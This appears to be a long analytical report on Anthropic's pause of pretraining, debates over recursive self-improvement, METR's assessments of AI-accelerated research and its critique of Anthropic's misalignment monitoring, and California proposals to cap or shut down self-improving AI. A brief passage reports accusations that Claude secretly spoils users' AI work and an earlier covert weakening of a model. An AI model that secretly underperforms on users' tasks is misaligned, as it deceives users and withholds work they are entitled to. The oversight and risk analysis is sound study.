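Amodei thinks the pause campaigners proposed in 2023 would have achieved little. The models of the time could not deceive people or act competently in the world, so researchers would have had little to study. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he thinks an extra year or two of research before AI becomes critically powerful could greatly reduce the danger. A campaigner could answer that the industry might have used the three years since 2023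 to prepare laws and inspections, which do not require a dangerous model to study.

In Part 2, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for American legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models and submit to outside testing and audits. Evaluators would work inside the companies. A "speed limit" would prevent full RSI by making a company wait before it used a much stronger new model to help build the next one. The last of his five principles, pacing the frontier itself, would let the government block training it considered too risky. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws. He opposes weakening companies' liability for the harm they cause.

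None of this halts AI development. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, its benefits are enormous, and he believes people can build it safely. The benefits matter to him personally because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Each year of delay would presumably mean some deaths that AI-assisted medicine could have prevented. Callender would reply that no cure can make up for a serious chance of extinction, so the disagreement depends on how large that chance is and how much a slower pace would reduce it.

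The point about authoritarian states is a stronger argument against stopping than against slowing down. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Two 90-day waits could use up a six-month lead if the Americans made no progress during them and Chinese developers kept their pace, but Amodei supports waits of about that length. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei reasons that the United States has other ways to hold China back, including tighter controls on chip exports, and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. A full halt would require a treaty with China, as Callender recognises in his list of conditions.

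### The delay to the next model

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, when it learns from an enormous quantity of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the numbers that store everything a model has learned, because anyone who stole a copy of them would have the whole model.

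Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident, nor any credible concern that one had occurred, had prompted the delay. Lotz reported that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. If rivals are three months behind, waiting six weeks is a real sacrifice because it gives up half of the lead. But six weeks is short compared with the extra year or two that Amodei hoped pacing would provide.

Along with the delay, Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees from pretraining to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards "for the indefinite future", according to Wright. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, thought it wrong to see only a delay, because the company was taking several costly steps at once. The transfer may outlast the delay and do more for safety, since it changes what the staff work on after January.

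Anthropic's other measure is an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research aimed at making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, noted, citing a Reuters report, that this is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

Suppose a company built a new model every 30 days and could not begin the next until it was free to use the last. A 14-day wait would stretch the cycle to 44 days, and a 90-day wait to 120. The actual effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using older models. If testers needed six months to find a hidden fault, a two-week wait would rarely be long enough. Amodei presents the two-week wait as a small first step, which is fair. He has an obvious reason not to adopt the longer wait alone, since rivals could overtake Anthropic while it waited.

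Parekh reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the news, after falling below their IPO price of $83 the week before. The rise may have had other causes, but it does not support the idea that any slowdown would lower the share price.

### Anthropic and the hunger striker

There is no evidence that Callender caused the delay, although it became public while he was sitting outside Anthropic's offices. Amodei had called for a slower pace more than two months before the strike began, and his stated reasons concern security and alignment. Raising security standards, rearranging a training schedule and reassigning more than 100 people would normally take longer than the one week between Callender's first day and the essay. The strike could have affected when Amodei published or how he worded the announcement, but neither Lotz nor Wright reported that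 it had.

The delay also meets none of Callender's conditions. Anthropic has not stopped research or training in general, and its existing models can still help develop new ones.

Anthropic has made no known public response to the strike. Callender says several employees expressed sympathy to him on the pavement, but nothing suggests that they spoke for the company. Judging by what Hubinger has written, many employees probably already share Callender's fear of extinction and still think their work at Anthropic reduces the danger.

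Soon after the shares began trading, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure", in a statement that Wright quotes. He was answering doubts about whether a public company could keep to its mission. The same principle would count against giving in to a hunger strike, although adopting a protester's good idea would not necessarily mean bending to pressure.

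### Objections from insiders and outside experts

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September publicly challenged Anthropic's argument, because he had worked at the company and no longer believed in it. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, reported in *AISN #81* (2026) that he had warned of human extinction and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. If he is right about Anthropic, the case for having a careful developer at the front does not apply to it, even if the theory is sound. Hubinger, who confirmed part of what Coxon had said, agreed that AI could kill everyone but judged that current models carry little risk, and he stayed at the company.

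On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, advised others to follow Coxon in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). His advice threatens Anthropic directly, because the Race to the Top depends on talented people choosing an employer for its safety practices. If those people left all the leading companies, Anthropic would lose both its safety researchers and its main means of influencing rivals.

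Anthropic would probably reply that if some staff left, those who remained would build the same models with less care. This is persuasive if the people who left would be hard to replace and managers listen to them while they are there, but less so if their presence mainly reassures the public. Employees can also send a message by leaving, as Coxon did. Amodei has said that companies pay attention when candidates explain why they turned down a job. They might pay even more attention to experienced staff who explained why they were leaving.

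Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing the manifestos of technology executives, agreed with Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he questioned whether the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow down, and a company in the lead can gain from rules that keep competitors in their current order.

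Anthropic's treatment of its customers adds to the same suspicion. Wright reported that Claude Opus 5.5 passes certain frontier AI development tasks to a less capable model, which Anthropic describes as a precaution against RSI. Some users also accuse Claude of secretly spoiling their AI work, although nobody has established that this is happening or that the precaution is the cause. Anthropic had covertly weakened an earlier model, Fable 5, at such work, and apologised for it. The restriction may be sensible, but it limits what outsiders can do with Claude while Anthropic keeps using its models to build their successors.

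In his November essay, Amodei asks for binding legislation and outside evaluators, which partly answers Karpf. Karpf's suspicion would be harder to dismiss if Anthropic supported only rules that did not burden it, but a government with the power to block risky training could block Anthropic's training too.

METR examined the company's safety claims in more detail than any of these critics. Its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 20 October, assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"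 and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Confidential examples also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's review is a serious problem for Anthropic's case. The company's business is to make its models more capable, and each new generation weakens METR's main reason for thinking them safe. Anthropic would then have to rely on its safeguards and detection methods, which METR trusted least.

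Anthropic can fairly say that METR reached this judgement because the company showed it material withheld from the public, and that a reckless developer would not have done so. Amodei also came close to accepting the criticism when he explained the delay six weeks after the review, writing that Anthropic's alignment and security did not yet meet the standard it wanted for its next model. The company has until January, or later if it extends the delay, to meet that standard. METR's findings suggest that outside evaluators, as well as Anthropic, should judge whether it has.

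## How close self-improving AI is, and who doubts it

By late 2026 AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, but no AI system had built its own successor without people. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Researchers disagree about whether this speed-up will lead to further speed-ups. If it does, AI research could be fully automated within a couple of years, but if computing power or good judgement runs short first, progress may stay fast without accelerating out of control.

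Some of the disagreement is over definitions. AI can speed up research that people do, for instance by writing an engineer's code. It can also design and run experiments itself after a person has chosen the problem and decided what counts as success. Anthropic defines RSI as AI building its own successor alone, which would require AI to make those choices too. A company whose code was all written by AI could still depend on its researchers to decide what the code is for.

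### The case for doubt

Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University who writes about algorithms and society, expects AI to keep progressing and sees little cause for alarm. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, he said that Anthropic's evidence, mainly that AI writes more of its code, showed a helpful technology rather than "a great leap". The history of programming partly supports his view. Programmers have used software to write software since the first compilers, which turn readable instructions into machine code, and they often use one version of a compiler to build the next. This made programmers far more productive, but the improvement never became self-sustaining because people still had to work out what to improve.

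Other critics question Anthropic's motives. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big AI companies were all joining the RSI "hype train". Anthropic published its June essay on the subject days after confidentially filing for its IPO. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) adds that four months earlier the company had dropped its central promise never to train a system unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had already accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning it wanted rules that would slow its rivals. Anthropic rejects the charge.

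These are good reasons to check Anthropic's claims, but they do not show that the claims are wrong. Google also has shares to sell, yet in October it reported that AI had not significantly sped up its research. Sacks's accusation is about who would gain from regulation. It could be true even if RSI were a year away, since a company can face a real danger and still ask for the rules that suit it best.

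Accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, need not doubt that RSI is coming. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, wants to "open it up and democratize it", in the words of a thread that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog in June. He fears that one company will keep the benefits and the power for itself. Howard argued that if Anthropic really wanted a slowdown, it would stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else have it. He thought the frontier would then stand still by definition, but a rival could use the model to build a better one. Still, he identified a real tension in Anthropic's position, since the company limits what outsiders can do with Claude.

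The doubt that is hardest to dismiss is that bottlenecks will limit how much AI can speed up research. Take an engineer who spends half her week writing code and the other half reading results, talking to colleagues and waiting for experiments. If AI made the coding instant, she would finish the same work in half the time, but she could go no faster until something else sped up. Programmers call this limit Amdahl's law. In AI research, every experiment needs time on expensive chips, however quickly someone wrote the code for it, and training a large model takes weeks or months. Somebody also has to decide which experiments get time on the chips.

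### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic published its main evidence in June, in *When AI builds itself*. It reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code that its staff merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warned that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

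Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, asked on the forum LessWrong what the eightfold figure implies for the speed of research. He argued that if other work were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could raise total code output only so far, and an engineer who spends half her week on other work could at most double hers. An eightfold rise therefore means that coding is not tied so tightly to the rest of the job. One likely reason is that engineers now have Claude write code they would once have thought not worth the effort. Anthropic gives an example from April, when Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge guessed that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but nobody would have spent that long on them. Kwa presented his conclusion as his own opinion and noted that colleagues at METR disagreed.

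Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff in March. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, and there is reason to agree. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. The March poll may have had enough respondents, but it also relied on staff's own estimates.

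Anthropic's tests of research under direction are more informative because they do not rely on anyone's impressions. The company gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The size of these numbers depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so the 52-fold result does not mean that real training runs would become 52 times faster. The comparison between models is still fair, and it shows a large gain in less than a year on a task with a fixed goal.

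Another experiment gave Claude agents more freedom. They had to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. They designed every experiment themselves, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing, but the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

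Anthropic thought people were still better than Claude at judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. To measure this, the company found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude what it would have done next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred Claude's suggestion only about 20% of the time. If good and bad moments were equally common, the judge would have preferred Claude's suggestion in about 42% of cases.

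Anthropic replies that AI progress rarely depends on flashes of genius. Researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at that. The company expects faster progress even if Claude never acquires good judgement, because each researcher can now direct far more work. This is a persuasive argument that AI will speed up research, but it does not show that Claude could take over the research. Anthropic also admits that human review of new code has already become a bottleneck.

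Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that for most tasks he would choose the company's model GPT-5.6 over a human research intern. The comparison is a good one because today's AI, like an intern, does real research on problems that someone else has picked.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment is the best evidence of the overall effect, because METR looked at how fast the models were improving as well as how busy the staff were. Its team worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on computing power, staff numbers and unreleased models. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

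The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reported METR's tentative estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, AI alone would have raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.8 times the old one. METR thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

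The estimate is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Most of the benchmarks consist of well-defined tasks with clear answers, which suit AI best. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR may have had stronger grounds than it could publish, but readers can't check them, and METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

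Even so, the result counts against those who expected AI to make little difference. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Mowshowitz recalled that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A figure below about 1.3 would have surprised METR. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have passed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

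### Google DeepMind's two accounts

By contrast, Google DeepMind found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in its own work, according to its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). AI was automating some parts of the process, but people remained involved, and getting from an idea to a finished model had not become much faster.

The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded much more enthusiastic in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article described this as AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug their successors.

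The two statements contradict each other much less if "recursive self-improvement" means AI that helps people develop AI, as it did in that article. AI could help with every model Google released without speeding up overall progress, if each improvement was harder to find than the last and AI only made up the difference. Faster releases also need not mean faster progress, since a company can release smaller improvements more often. The pace may have changed between the two statements, but less than two months is a short time for that. The October report is better evidence because the lab was answering a specific question in a formal safety assessment, while an interview is partly promotional.

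Google's finding also makes it harder to generalise from Anthropic. If automating parts of the work always doubled the pace of research, Google should have noticed it too. The two labs may use AI differently, or one of their assessments may be misleading.

### Whether AI can choose what to try

Researchers call the ability to pick good problems and experiments "research taste". It matters because chips are scarce, which limits how many experiments a team can run even when coding gets faster. A team that needs half as many experiments to reach a result has, in effect, doubled its computing power, so better taste could ease that limit.

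Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured part of this skill directly. They wrote eight research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test described experiments in words, and a separate coding agent did all the coding and ran them on a single chip. The model then studied the results and decided what to do next, with a limit of 40 hours of chip time. Twenty-four human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, used the same coding agent under the same limits. At least two experts attempted each task, and the researchers compared the models with the best human attempt.

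Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert, so a result that took that expert 40 hours of chip time would take the model about 17. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the advantage could be slight or very large. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

Jaffe and Sherburn also reported a result that sceptics should find encouraging. When they ignored efficiency and looked only at the quality of each model's final answer, progress had not accelerated, and scores doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The newest models reach a good answer much sooner than their predecessors, but the quality of final answers is not improving any faster. For building a better AI, that quality may matter more than speed. The tasks were also easy to check and gave quick feedback,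 whereas a researcher at a leading company may wait months to learn whether an idea works in a large model.

AI did much worse when it had to invent something. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to come up with a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time and achieved at most 15% of the improvement that the published technique did. This was an early test with only one invention to match, and newer models may do better. Still, it comes closer than TasteVal to testing what a model would have to do to build its successor alone.

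Models are also weak judges of other people's ideas. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers would agree with one another an estimated 77% of the time. Two of the three authors work at Anthropic, so they had no obvious reason to make Claude look bad.

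*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in more than 90,000 research proposals. Models that had read the scientific literature up to 2025 could predict the broad directions researchers would take in 2026 but fell far behind in proposing concrete approaches. The test may be unfair to the most inventive proposals, because an original idea that nobody published in 2026 would have scored badly. But together with the other results, the finding suggests that AI is at its best once somebody has turned a vague aim into a task that can be scored.

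### When a speed-up would feed itself

A simple model helps to explain why some people expect an explosion and others expect steady progress. Let S be the quality of AI software, and assume that AI does all the research, so that research goes twice as fast whenever S doubles. Assume also that S grows as the total research done so far, R, raised to some power r:

S ∝ Rʳ

The number r measures how much S rises as research accumulates. Doubling the total amount of research ever done multiplies S by 1.4 when r is 0.5, by 2 when r is 1, and by 4 when r is 2. The table shows what follows if the first doubling of S takes a year.

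| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time to reach eight times the quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 84 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 36 months |
| 2 | 12 months | about 8.5 months | 6 months | about 26.5 months |

After each doubling, AI works twice as fast, but the next doubling takes more research because the easier improvements are gone. When r is 0.5, it takes four times as much research, so the wait is twice as long. When r is 1, it takes twice as much, so the wait stays the same. When r is 2, it takes only 1.4 times as much, so each doubling comes faster than the last. If that continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months. That is impossible, so some limit missing from the model would have to end the acceleration first.

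An r of 1 is therefore the dividing line. Above it, software improvements would keep accelerating even if nobody bought more chips, a possibility that Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined in 2025 as a "software intelligence explosion". Published forecasts disagree about how likely this is. The AI Futures Model, a forecasting tool, gave a 51% chance that better experimental taste alone could set off such a loop. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their own trend into it, the chance rose to 88%, and the median date for AI that far surpasses humans moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. Such a large change from one new benchmark shows that the forecast is not firm. Jaffe and Sherburn called their substitution naive. It assumes that results from eight tasks apply to frontier research and that taste will keep doubling every three months.

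The model leaves out most of the bottlenecks that sceptics worry about. Research needs chips as well as good software, so doubling S would less than double the speed of real research. A new AI system takes time to train, however clever its designers are. People still do part of the work, and r could fall as the best ideas run out. The model also leaves out the effect of AI companies hiring more people and buying more chips, which would speed up progress. This could explain how AI advanced so quickly in recent years even if r is below 1.

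METR's finding of a doubled pace does not establish whether r is above or below 1 at Anthropic, because AI's shift from contributing little to contributing a great deal could double the pace once whatever the value of r. A second doubling without a matching increase in staff or chips would indicate a loop. An r below 1 does not make the technology safe. In the slowest case in the table, AI software still becomes eight times better in seven years, and testers could fall behind well before then if their own methods did not improve.

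### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who heads its research institute, puts the chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he described a system that, when told "Make a better version of yourself," would do so completely autonomously. This is RSI in Anthropic's strict sense, so Clark is forecasting much more than faster research. He also co-wrote *When AI builds itself*, so his forecast and that essay are not independent evidence.

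The writer Benjamin Todd expects it sooner. He extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to automating all of it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz, who reported Todd's estimate, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away. He also stressed that METR had observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but regretted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis behind that finding.

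Extending a trend works only if the last tasks to automate are no harder than the first. Owen and Bye's experiment gives reason to doubt that, because agents that write excellent code recovered so little of one human invention. Clark's date looks more plausible than Todd's, but 60% still seems high because AI would need to get much better at judgement, where the evidence is weakest. Even a one-in-four chance by the end of 2028 would be alarming if the consequences could be as bad as Anthropic fears. Callender's argument doesn't depend on Clark being right about the date, only on the possibility being years away rather than decades.

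### Measurements that would separate the views

Randomised trials could show how much AI speeds up research without relying on researchers' estimates of their own productivity. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot in which METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The pilot tested only one short task with an easily measured goal. The case for expecting bottlenecks would be much weaker if METR found the same advantage in projects that last for months and compete for scarce chips, but Giansiracusa's view would look stronger if the advantage shrank to 1.1 or 1.2 times.

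Trials like this will become harder to design. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned that the abilities that matter most for AI research are getting harder to measure. Evaluators are running out of tasks that are difficult for the best models. Ho (2026), in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, has proposed tracking automation instead with a catalogue of AI research tasks, modelled on O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of the tasks that make up each occupation. Such a catalogue could show whether the tasks left to people were dwindling or had stayed the same for a year.

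To find out whether faster AI progress is speeding up further progress, METR would need to repeat its assessment of Anthropic every few months, with fewer redactions, and other companies would need to allow the same. The key measure is the pace of improvement after subtracting the effect of extra chips and staff. A rise from twice the old rate to three or four times would suggest that progress was compounding, while a pace that stayed at twice the old rate would suggest a one-time gain from a powerful tool.

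The most direct test of whether AI could build its successor alone would be a small-scale contest. Evaluators could give an AI system and a team of researchers the same chips and the same starting model, and see who trained the better successor. Nobody would help the AI choose what to try. If the AI won, its successor could enter the next round. If the AI matched the researchers and its successors kept improving over several rounds, sceptics would have to concede that RSI was possible at that scale. If it needed a person's help when it got stuck, or if the gains faded after a round or two, Clark would have good reason to move his date.

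## Whether a halt could be brought about

Nobody with the power to halt recursive self-improvement (RSI) is about to do so. Anthropic's leaders could stop their own company's work on it but think this would achieve little. Governor Newsom has no clear legal power to stop AI research, and President Trump has shown no wish to. A treaty would probably take years. The most promising route is a California bill, introduced on 7 December, that would limit how much computing power the largest AI companies can use for RSI.

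### If Anthropic stopped alone

Anthropic could quickly begin a halt on its own, since its founders control most of the shareholder votes. The main objection is that its rivals would carry on. Noah Giansiracusa, the mathematician who doubts that RSI is near, told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown even leaving China aside, because Elon Musk would never agree to one. Musk has since backed Amodei's September call for a slower pace, as Axios reported in December, but endorsing a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out. A halt might also help Anthropic's competitors, who could hire its researchers and rent the chips it no longer needed.

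The best reply is that if Anthropic stopped, its rivals would find it harder to defend continuing. Each leading company can now say that another would take its place if it stopped, and Anthropic is one of the companies its rivals can point to. Politicians would also find it hard to dismiss the fear of extinction as marketing if a company worth more than a trillion dollars gave up its main business because of it.

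That reply is more convincing about politicians than about rivals. OpenAI and Google could still cite each other, and both could cite China, as a reason to continue. Anthropic's six-week training delay is a small test of the idea, and no other company is known to have matched it. But Anthropic plans to end the delay in January, so it puts far less pressure on rivals than a permanent halt would.

Under Callender's version of the halt, Anthropic would also lobby for a treaty rather than simply leaving AI development to other companies. Its lobbying budget would be enormous at first but would shrink as customers moved to competitors' newer models, so Anthropic would have to win over governments quickly.

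### If Anthropic's rivals stopped too

A conditional halt is a company's promise to stop if its main rivals stop too. A company that makes this promise loses little if its rivals refuse, and if they all made it, they could stop without any of them falling behind. One of the 2025 hunger strikers asked Google DeepMind for such a commitment, according to Particle.news' *Hunger Strikes at Anthropic and DeepMind Push for Coordinated Pause*.

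Anthropic came close to making such a promise in June. It supported a pause if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" (Fortune, 2026) agreed to stop on the same terms, and if there was a credible way to confirm that the others had slowed down. These conditions are reasonable, but a single important Chinese company could prevent the pause by refusing. Anthropic did not answer Scientific American's questions about how the pause would work. It said it would spend the following months bringing governments, researchers and rivals together to find out whether a coordinated slowdown was practical.

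Many people in the industry want that option. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. More than 1,300 had signed by 6 August, when *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) assessed the letter's argument. The signatories believed that frontier companies were close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that developing a way to slow down was a good response. They asked for tools that governments could use later, whereas Callender wants a halt now.

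A private agreement is risky because antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, even if their motives are good. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said safety work need not wait for a waiver. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

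The antitrust risk depends on how the companies stop. Anthropic could halt alone without agreeing anything with a competitor, so antitrust law is a poor excuse for a single company to do nothing. Companies may also lobby the government together for a law that slows them all down, because US courts generally protect such lobbying from antitrust claims. A private deal between Anthropic and OpenAI to delay their next models would be much riskier, which gives companies a good reason to want government involvement.

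### California

A special session is a sitting of the California Legislature outside its normal calendar. Only the governor can call one, and lawmakers may pass laws only on the subjects the governor names. Newsom could therefore call a session on RSI, but he could not make lawmakers vote for anything.

On 23 November, the day Callender stopped eating, Newsom told the Sacramento Press Club that he would "love to do it", referring to a special session on AI safety, but needed the Legislature's leaders as a partner. Focal News reported in *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026) that those leaders had made no public commitment. Newsom had reason to be cautious. Miller reported in *Why a signature Newsom power move flopped in the last days* (2026) that the outgoing governor's habit of making last-minute demands on lawmakers had failed him at the end of the summer session.

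By 1 December, a special session under Newsom looked less likely. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reported that the decision would more likely fall to Xavier Becerra, who takes over as governor on 4 January. Becerra has promised to move quickly with the Legislature on safety standards and shutdown powers, but has not committed to a special session. Newsom said a session would let new laws take effect immediately, but the state constitution requires a two-thirds vote in each house for that. Otherwise, a law takes effect on the 91st day after the session ends.

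Like Callender, the grassroots campaign AI Special Session asks people to phone the governor. *Newsom: call a special session on AI safety* asks Californians to make three calls, which it says take about five minutes. The campaign wants lawmakers to cap automated AI research immediately. Newsom's office is not known to have responded to the calls. His remarks at the press club show that he was already considering a session, so they are not evidence that the calls or the hunger strike persuaded him.

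The campaign disagrees with Newsom mainly about timing. On 18 November his administration published an 85-page report recommending that the state gain a standby power to cap RSI, for use once automated research created a material risk of catastrophe, according to the Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately," the report says. The campaigners reply that by the time the danger is clear it may be too late. Anthropic has admitted that it noticed jumps in its own speed only afterwards, which supports their argument.

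Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) describes another recommendation, which would let officials order a dangerous model to be shut down if it had gone wrong and the company refused to contain it. Companies would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The disclosure rule might matter most for RSI, because the state would struggle to limit automated AI development without measuring it.

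These are requests for new powers, which suggests that the governor does not think he already has them. His September order told state agencies to draft AI safety rules, including a version of the "kill switch" he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). A governor can direct agencies but cannot order a private company to stop research just because he thinks it unwise. California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, is a transparency act (Ziosi, 2026, *Trust but Verify*). The further order Newsom promised on 1 December would help agencies prepare for laws that lawmakers have not yet passed. It would not halt RSI, so it would not meet Callender's condition.

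In theory, Newsom could try to halt AI research by proclaiming a state of emergency, which would let him use the state's authority to protect public safety directly. He did this in March 2020, when he ordered Californians to stay at home because of Covid-19. AI companies would surely sue, arguing that a feared catastrophe is not an existing emergency, and Newsom would have to explain why he was imposing a halt weeks after his administration advised against an immediate cap.

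A new law would have a much firmer legal basis. On 7 December, State Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. It would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving AI companies can use for RSI, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The companies would file monthly safety reports for independent verification, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter.

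If the office set the cap at 10%, a company with 100,000 chips could use 10,000 of them for RSI. If the company bought another 100,000, it could use 20,000. The office could respond by lowering the cap to 5% at a quarterly adjustment. It would also have to decide which work counts as RSI. An engineer who asks Claude to fix a bug in a training program is using AI to build AI, but few people would call that a dangerous loop.

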